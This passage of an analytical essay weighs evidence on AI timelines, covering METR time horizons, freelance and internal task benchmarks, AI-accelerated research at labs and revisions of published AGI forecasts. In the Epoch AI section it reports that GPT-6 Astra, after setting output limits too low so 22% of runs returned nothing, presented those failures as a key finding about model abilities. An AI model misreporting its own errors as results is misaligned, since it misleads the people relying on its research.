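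Some of this has changed since 2025. Horizons at 50% success are far longer, and models can now operate a computer and search long documents, so ordinary files are less of an obstacle. Horizons at 99% success may have grown much less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell about tenfold when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%, a fourfold increase in the odds of success. Going from 50% to 99% is a 99-fold increase in the odds, which would cut the horizon about 2,000-fold if the same relationship held. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same shape, its 40-hour horizon at 50% success would fall to a little over a minute at 99%. Such extrapolations are unreliable, but METR's chart gives no good evidence that AI is much closer to doing work that needs 99% reliability.

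### Freelance projects

The biggest change since 2025 is that researchers have tested AI on more real work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, across 23 fields. An agent succeeded only if its result was judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%). A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article attributed 45.6% of the failures to work below a professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files.

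*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

This is strong evidence that progress on benchmarks can carry over to paid work. Within 13 months, it was clear that the 2.5% had not meant such work would be out of reach for years.

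Freelance projects are probably easier to hand over than most jobs, though. A client who hires a stranger has to write down what they want and attach the files, so the brief already contains most of the context. The freelancer doesn't need to know the company's history, such as why the sales team disliked the last redesign. Even so, a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would have to reject more than half of the results.

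### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's test uses tasks that its staff regularly do, where knowing the organisation matters more. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI scored the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

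Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Astra could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, it set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean one.

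In Hong's second round, published in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness because a model that can't recognise its draft as worse has no indication that the draft needs improving.

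A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still pass no tasks, because passing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would pass only about 2% of the time. Raising that chance to 99% would raise the pass rate to about 82%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the change would be less abrupt, but a model could still go from failing most tasks to passing most of them fairly quickly.

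The lack of passes also leaves out a success. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If Epoch removes each task that models master, models will always fail the remaining tasks, however much of the job AI has taken over. A running count of the tasks Epoch has automated would measure progress better.

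### Delegated research at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's researchers have early access to the best agents, know how to use them and want them to work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how they use agents in their research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated shares of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help:

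| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over those months. Estimated success rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

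Agents can be very useful long before they can work alone. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, though, and running time doesn't measure the quality of the work. Researchers interviewed for the report still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

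We can roughly estimate OpenAI's internal time horizon from the table by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges) and fitting METR's curve to the success rates. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the October estimate.

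Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some parts of this work with humans still involved. Google's horizon appears similar to OpenAI's. Figures the writer Ramez Naam calculated from company data imply 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI.

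### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, and set out his case in September in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). Two months later, he argued that extrapolated benchmark horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

Naam estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so these figures aren't direct comparisons with METR's measurements. Multiplying the internal horizons by his ratios gives benchmark horizons of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

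The internal figure of 12 minutes for OpenAI seems reasonable, since fitting METR's curve to the two October success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The benchmark figure may be too high. If Astra's 80% horizon were about four hours, a tenth of its 50% horizon, the gap with OpenAI's work would shrink from 33-fold to 20-fold.

Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, using an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI systems on 1 September. If the 50% horizon is again ten times the 80% horizon, it would be more than six work weeks, but METR found about one work week for Astra. The larger ratios therefore seem to be better evidence against the extrapolated 26.7-hour horizon than against METR's own measurements.

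The human times may not be comparable either. METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for its own researchers. If a newcomer would take three times as long, a 12-minute internal task would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink by a factor of three.

Some real tasks may also be impossible, such as finding a fault that doesn't exist. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible for anyone, agents would have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the longer ones. Their estimated 80% horizon would then rise from 16 to about 33 minutes.

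The 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold with a four-hour benchmark horizon, tripled human times and an allowance for impossible tasks. But the last two adjustments are guesses, and other errors could make the gap larger. For example, researchers probably delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well, which raises the success rate. By ErnestScribbler's estimate, systematic error in METR's human times could shift the benchmark horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the gap could be anywhere from 14-fold to 76-fold before any other adjustment.

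A ratio of hours may also exaggerate the difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder as their length increases from two to 30 minutes. If the same is true of company work, an agent with a 12-minute horizon needs only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes, which would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 13-fold.

Another objection in Naam's addendum is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and it supplied some of the ratings itself. This measure can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unassisted success, so it doesn't settle the objection. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish data as detailed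 as OpenAI's.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of task AI can do reliably in a real job. There is good evidence of a substantial gap between the two, but only weak evidence that it is exactly 33-fold.

### A fixed delay or slower progress

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would simply be some months behind the benchmarks:

delay = log₂(33) × 3.6 months = 5.04 × 3.6, or about 18 months

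At a seven-month doubling time, the same gap would mean a delay of about 35 months. Either way, the delay would be the same for a day-long task and a year-long one, because both horizons would grow at the same rate.

A widening gap means that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon. The table starts with Naam's 80% horizons for OpenAI, which are 6.6 hours on benchmarks and 12 minutes on real work. It compares a fixed gap with a widening one, where the horizon on real work doubles every 7.2 months, taking twice as long as the benchmark horizon.

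| Target at 80% success | Benchmark | Real work, fixed gap | Real work, half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 1 month | 19 months | 38 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 17 months | 35 months | 70 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The delay in the last column grows from 37 months for a day-long task to 66 months for a year-long one. Adding a constant 18 months to METR's trend would give dates that are far too early.

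Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations. The March and October figures are consistent with that: fitting the curve to them gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of roughly 19 months. But this estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the March success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been under six minutes and the doubling time about four and a half months. The 50% horizon, which is closer to the data, doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

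The success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which multiplied the odds of success by 27. On METR's formula, with a typical slope, that is equivalent to five to seven doublings of the time horizon. The conversion is crude because nobody has fitted METR's curve to these projects, but it suggests that progress on freelance work has been at least as fast as on METR's tasks. The gap between benchmarks and real work may therefore be widening for research inside AI companies and narrowing for self-contained freelance projects.

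### Slow adoption

Companies can have good reasons to ignore a system whose abilities are improving fast. AI could therefore be this capable without having replaced many more workers or raised productivity sharply, though people sometimes argue otherwise.

Suppose a freelance project costs $500, an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client pays a freelancer as well. The expected cost of trying AI first, with success rate p, is then

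expected cost = $120 + (1 − p) × $500

Trying AI first has an expected cost of about $608 at a 2.5% success rate and $515 at 21%, so going straight to a freelancer is cheaper. At 41.3%, the expected cost falls to about $414, and trying AI first becomes worthwhile. These costs are made up, but they show how adoption could stay near zero while the success rate rises from 2.5% to 21%, then increase quickly after one more model release.

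Organisations also have to change how they work before they can use an AI well. Someone may need to give it access to files, record unwritten rules, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. These changes could delay its use for years after the model is good enough.

Productivity statistics are an even less direct measure. Epoch AI cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. If AI could do a tenth of those tasks at almost no cost, and they took as much working time as the average task, it would save about 3.5% of all working time. Spread over five years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

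Surveys of workers can't easily separate these explanations. In a 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, 27% of respondents said they had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work, and 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. The first answer includes both people whom AI couldn't help and people whose employers had never asked them to try it.

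Slow adoption is better evidence that AI lacks an ability when other explanations, such as lack of access or interest, are unlikely. OpenAI's researchers already use agents for hours every day, so neither can explain why those agents completed only 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That completion rate is much better evidence of what AI can do than a country's productivity is.

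## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

Anyone who extends METR's curve assumes that whatever has pushed it up will continue. The main candidates are computing power, reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, better methods, and AI's own help with AI research.

### Computing power

Developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, cites an estimate that computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons grew at about the same rate. At 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run would become a $525 billion one in five years if chips didn't get cheaper. Chips do get cheaper, but the post still projects that continuing this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Some people inside AI companies have therefore forecast that AGI will most likely arrive either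 during the rush to buy chips or many years later.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) describes a more pessimistic view from Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware. In December 2025, he predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027. He pointed out that one new generation of AI chips tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next gave only 2.5 times the performance for the same increase in power. Performance per watt therefore rose by about 76% and then by about 47%. The smaller gain makes progress more expensive, but it is still far from a stall.

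Companies can also keep buying more chips as long as they have the money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Revenue can't grow that fast for long, and a company that has ordered chips expecting it to will have to cut back when growth slows.

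### The slowdown forecast for 2026

*METR Time Horizons* also argued that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that developers could not sustain for long. At first, reinforcement learning took up very little of their computing. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a company can multiply it by ten and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes half, multiplying it by ten makes the whole budget 5.5 times larger. The post predicted that developers would reach that stage within about a year. Its best guess was that the doubling time for horizons, then about 3.5 months, would start to lengthen in 2026 and be back at seven months in 2027.

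METR's November update shows no such slowdown so far, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of the argument. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning.

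Reinforcement learning may have kept producing gains for longer than the post assumed, or its gains may have slowed and something else replaced them. Commenters on the post noticed that horizons at 80% success had risen quickly up to OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and then returned to their earlier slope. That would fit the second explanation, but it rests on a handful of points. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing how developers divide up their computing.

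The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it can still come true. From a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, doubling every seven months would give about 180 hours by December 2027, and doubling every 3.6 months would give about 720. Those figures are far enough apart to distinguish the two rates, even with METR's large margins of error.

A slowdown also wouldn't undo the progress already made. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times longer than they would be after two years of doubling every seven months. Even if the slower rate returned tomorrow, AI would be about two years ahead of the old trend.

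### AI's help with AI research

AI's help with AI research could outlast the other causes, because each better model can speed up work on the next. The best evidence on this help is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

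Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached its estimate. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. So Anthropic has made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

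Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

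Much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. The internal models rule that out. Gary Marcus has used public scores to argue against an acceleration. According to Voss, he points out that GPT-6 Astra raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 163 to 169 without any break in the trend. METR's time-horizon trend, also based on public models, shows no doubling of pace in 2026 either.

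That would matter less if outsiders could see the rest of the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. METR took no payment and had seen the data, so its judgement deserves real weight, but readers can't check it.

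AECI is also limited because it measures well-specified work, which AI is already best at, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturated. METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train a model. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

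Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than that. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and only the methods have sped up, they have to advance three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two are about equally important:

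speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing, a threefold speed-up in research then needs nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that computing for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy them more computing, since otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test. Tadepalli uses a similar model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing stays fixed, but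 only three times the labour if computing also triples. On this account, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experiments and final training runs are separate uses of chips.

A forecast depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI labour and how much to chips, because each new model brings faster AI labour at almost no extra cost, while chips have to be bought. Cotra warns in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The smaller AI labour's share is, the more that extrapolation depends on Anthropic's budget.

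A tenfold gain in labour is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, where agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. An assistant can save a lot of time without finishing any task alone, but probably not the nine-tenths that a tenfold gain requires. The staff reports that support the tenfold figure are guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

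Even the lower estimates surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose model of AI progress Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the pace of research only once models had horizons of about six months, in early 2028. That doubling may have happened at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. So either AI can speed up research a lot while still fairly limited, or METR's estimate is too high.

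### Two hypotheses about the missing abilities

Faster progress brings AGI closer only if it is towards the abilities that AI still lacks, such as learning on the job for months. One hypothesis is that present methods will supply these abilities with more training, more computing and better harnesses. Another is that at least one of those abilities needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

To put numbers on this, let AGI mean a single system that can learn and do almost any job at a computer about as well as a well-educated adult with the same months of experience. Suppose that such a system has an 80% chance of arriving within five years if present methods are enough. If a new idea is needed, suppose that the chance is 3% each year. The chance of getting through five years without it is then 0.97^5, or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that it arrives. With w as the forecaster's confidence in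 the first hypothesis,

P(AGI within five years) = w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.14

| Confidence that present methods are enough | Contribution if they are | Contribution if they aren't | Chance of AGI by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 7% | 47% |
| 80% | 64% | 3% | 67% |

The 80% and the 3% are invented, but three people who agreed on both could still give forecasts of 27%, 47% and 67% if they differed on w, their confidence in present methods. Each ten-point increase in w raises the forecast by six to seven points. With w at 50%, cutting the 80% to 60% lowers the forecast from 47% to 37%, about the same effect as reducing w by 15 points.

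The capability curve is weak evidence about w because it would look much the same under both hypotheses. Models will get better at software, mathematics and puzzle games whether present methods are enough for everything or are enough for those things but useless for learning a trade. Suppose METR's trend has a 90% chance of continuing through 2028 under the first hypothesis and a 75% chance under the second. If it does continue, someone who started with w at 50% should raise it to about 55%, which moves the forecast from 47% to 50%.

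A break in the curve would be more informative. It has a 10% chance under the first hypothesis and a 25% chance under the second, so seeing one would lower w to 29% and the forecast to about 33%. Enthusiasts therefore shouldn't treat each new point on the line as a fresh argument, while sceptics who predicted a plateau could reasonably treat one as important evidence if it comes.

AI's help with research also affects the second hypothesis, because AI might help find the new idea. If it doubled the yearly chance of finding it from 3% to 6%, the five-year chance would rise from 14% to 27%. That would raise the forecast of someone with 20% confidence in present methods from 27% to 37%, but the forecast of someone with 80% confidence only from 67% to 69%. So the METR assessment should matter most to people who think present methods will fail. But they can fairly reply that METR measured progress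 on well-specified tasks, and an undiscovered idea can't be specified in advance.

### What the published forecasts predict

Published forecasts of "AGI" use different standards, and some don't concern AGI at all.

| Forecast | Made in | What it is about | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey of 475 researchers | March 2025 | Scaling current approaches until they yield AGI | 76% say "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
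| Yarrow | April 2025 | AGI existing or being imminent on 1 January 2030 | No |
| Yarrow | November 2025 | AGI that learns quickly from little data, by the end of 2032 | Below 0.1% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An AI that replaces all of a company's software engineers | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | An AI that replaces all of a company's AI researchers | 50% before 2029 |
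| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI that replaces all of a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The AAAI survey question that Voss reports had no date in it, though people often cite the survey as evidence that AGI is far off. The question comes closer to measuring w, but 76% of respondents calling an outcome unlikely doesn't mean it has a 24% chance of happening. If the sceptical 76% gave it a 20% chance on average and the rest gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%. The question was also about scaling, and a researcher could doubt that bigger models alone are enough while expecting a lot from reinforcement learning and better memory. Most importantly, the answers date from early 2025, before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Unique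 Games Conjecture. Asking the same question again now would be more useful than arguing further about the old answers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, is unusual because it publishes its revisions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing and staff.

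*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder", the date by which he gives it a 50% chance, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined as having arrived when an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Neither the three-year nor the one-year requirement was based on a measurement, so a good part of the revision came from a change of opinion about how long the horizon has to be.

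In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to reduce this dependence on horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding a method that starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolates until the speed-up is large enough for full automation. Their dates got slightly earlier. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They use the term roughly to mean that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

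A forecaster who made no revisions during 2026 would have been ignoring a lot of evidence, although the November revision relies heavily on a single assessment with most of its evidence redacted. Even if the forecast for 2027 is correct, it won't settle the date of AGI by the standard used above, because AI research is only one field. It would probably bring that date closer, since the AI researchers might then find the missing idea.

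News reports can lag behind changes in forecasts. Voss reported in a headline on 12 October 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back to 2034, but that revision dated from January, and Kokotajlo had since moved his dates earlier twice. Within weeks of the January revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had tried to correct misunderstandings of it in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Voss's article also quotes François Chollet's view that the focus on language models has set AGI back by five to ten years. Chollet expressed this view in 2024, before language models did well on any of his ARC-AGI benchmarks.

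### Yarrow's reasons, a year and a half later

Yarrow's forecasts are the firmest on the sceptical side, and they came with reasons that anyone can now check.

| Reason given in 2025 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models do very badly on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Gone, with the best models above 95% on both |
| Progress is slow and incremental | Gone for software and mathematics |
| No language model has had a correct and novel idea | Gone since the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
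| Models can't learn from video as they do from text | Weaker, since some now learn useful things from it |
| Progress on driverless cars and robots is dismal | Already wrong about cars in 2025, and weaker for robots |
| Most experts expect AGI much later | Out of date until someone asks them again |
| AI has had little effect on productivity | Largely stands, but says little about ability |
| Skills stay frozen after training | Stands, except for what fits into notes |
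| AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that could take decades | Open, and much the same as the second hypothesis |

In discussing the April forecast, Yarrow wrote that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress towards AGI, that several years without one would show slow progress, and that even 100% wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI. Yarrow can therefore still deny that AGI exists without changing the standard. But the high scores came well within two years, and by Yarrow's own account they are evidence of progress, so the forecast should have changed.

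*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* also claimed that scaling was "running out of steam" and predicted that this would become increasingly apparent over the coming years. One year is too short to refute that prediction, but the first year's results went against it. The argument that electricity would limit further reinforcement learning failed to predict what models would be able to do in 2026, though its physics hasn't been shown to be wrong.

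The two reasons that hold up best, frozen skills and missing breakthroughs, could justify putting the chance that present methods are enough at 20%, or even 10%, but they can't easily justify a forecast of less than one in a thousand. Under the illustrative numbers, such a forecast would require less than one chance in 800 that present methods are enough, even if no new idea could arrive in time. Few people know anything about an unsolved research problem with that much confidence. Yet in late November 2025 Yarrow went further and lowered the forecast to below 0.02%, with a deadline two years later.

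If a forecast starts at one in a thousand, only very strong evidence can make it large. If the results of 2026 were ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2032 as in one where it doesn't, the forecast would rise only to about 1%. Anyone who takes the original number seriously should still make that tenfold change.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

A forecast that can fail needs a standard and a probability as well as a date, and it should name in advance some results that would change the probability. A person who is 50% confident in present methods, and accepts the other illustrative numbers, might write:

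By 31 December 2031, an AI system will start ten office jobs that an independent panel has drawn at random. Without retraining by its developer, it will do at least eight of them as well as the median human newcomer after six months. The probability that this forecast comes true is 47%.

This standard leaves out manual work, so someone who thinks AGI requires it would need a harder test and a lower probability. Drawing the jobs at random keeps a developer from preparing for particular ones, and six months is long enough to test continual learning.

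A trial with a single job could come years before the deadline, and it would be better evidence about w than another point on METR's curve. Suppose the chance that a system could, by 2028, keep improving for six months as a newcomer does is 60% if present methods are enough and 10% if they aren't. Success would raise w from 50% to 86% and the forecast to about 71%. If the system stopped improving after a few weeks, w would fall to 31% and the forecast to about 34%. Anyone who disagrees with these percentages can substitute their own, as long as they write them down before the trial.

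The time horizon can serve as a second check, with 180 and 720 hours as markers for December 2027. But METR may not have enough long tasks by then, so the forecast should name a substitute, such as the share of freelance projects that AI completes to a professional standard.

A forecast's conditions also need precise definitions. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is reasonable, since a delay caused by a law would not be evidence about what was technically possible. But if 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, after a few short pauses and one new regulation, the project and its critics will disagree about whether the forecast failed. They could avoid this by agreeing now on how many months of delay would count as substantial.

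Even a clear forecast leaves some room for argument about how to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each measurable prediction in *AI 2027* a pace, where 100% means exactly on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figures but also published the others, so readers who disagree can use those.
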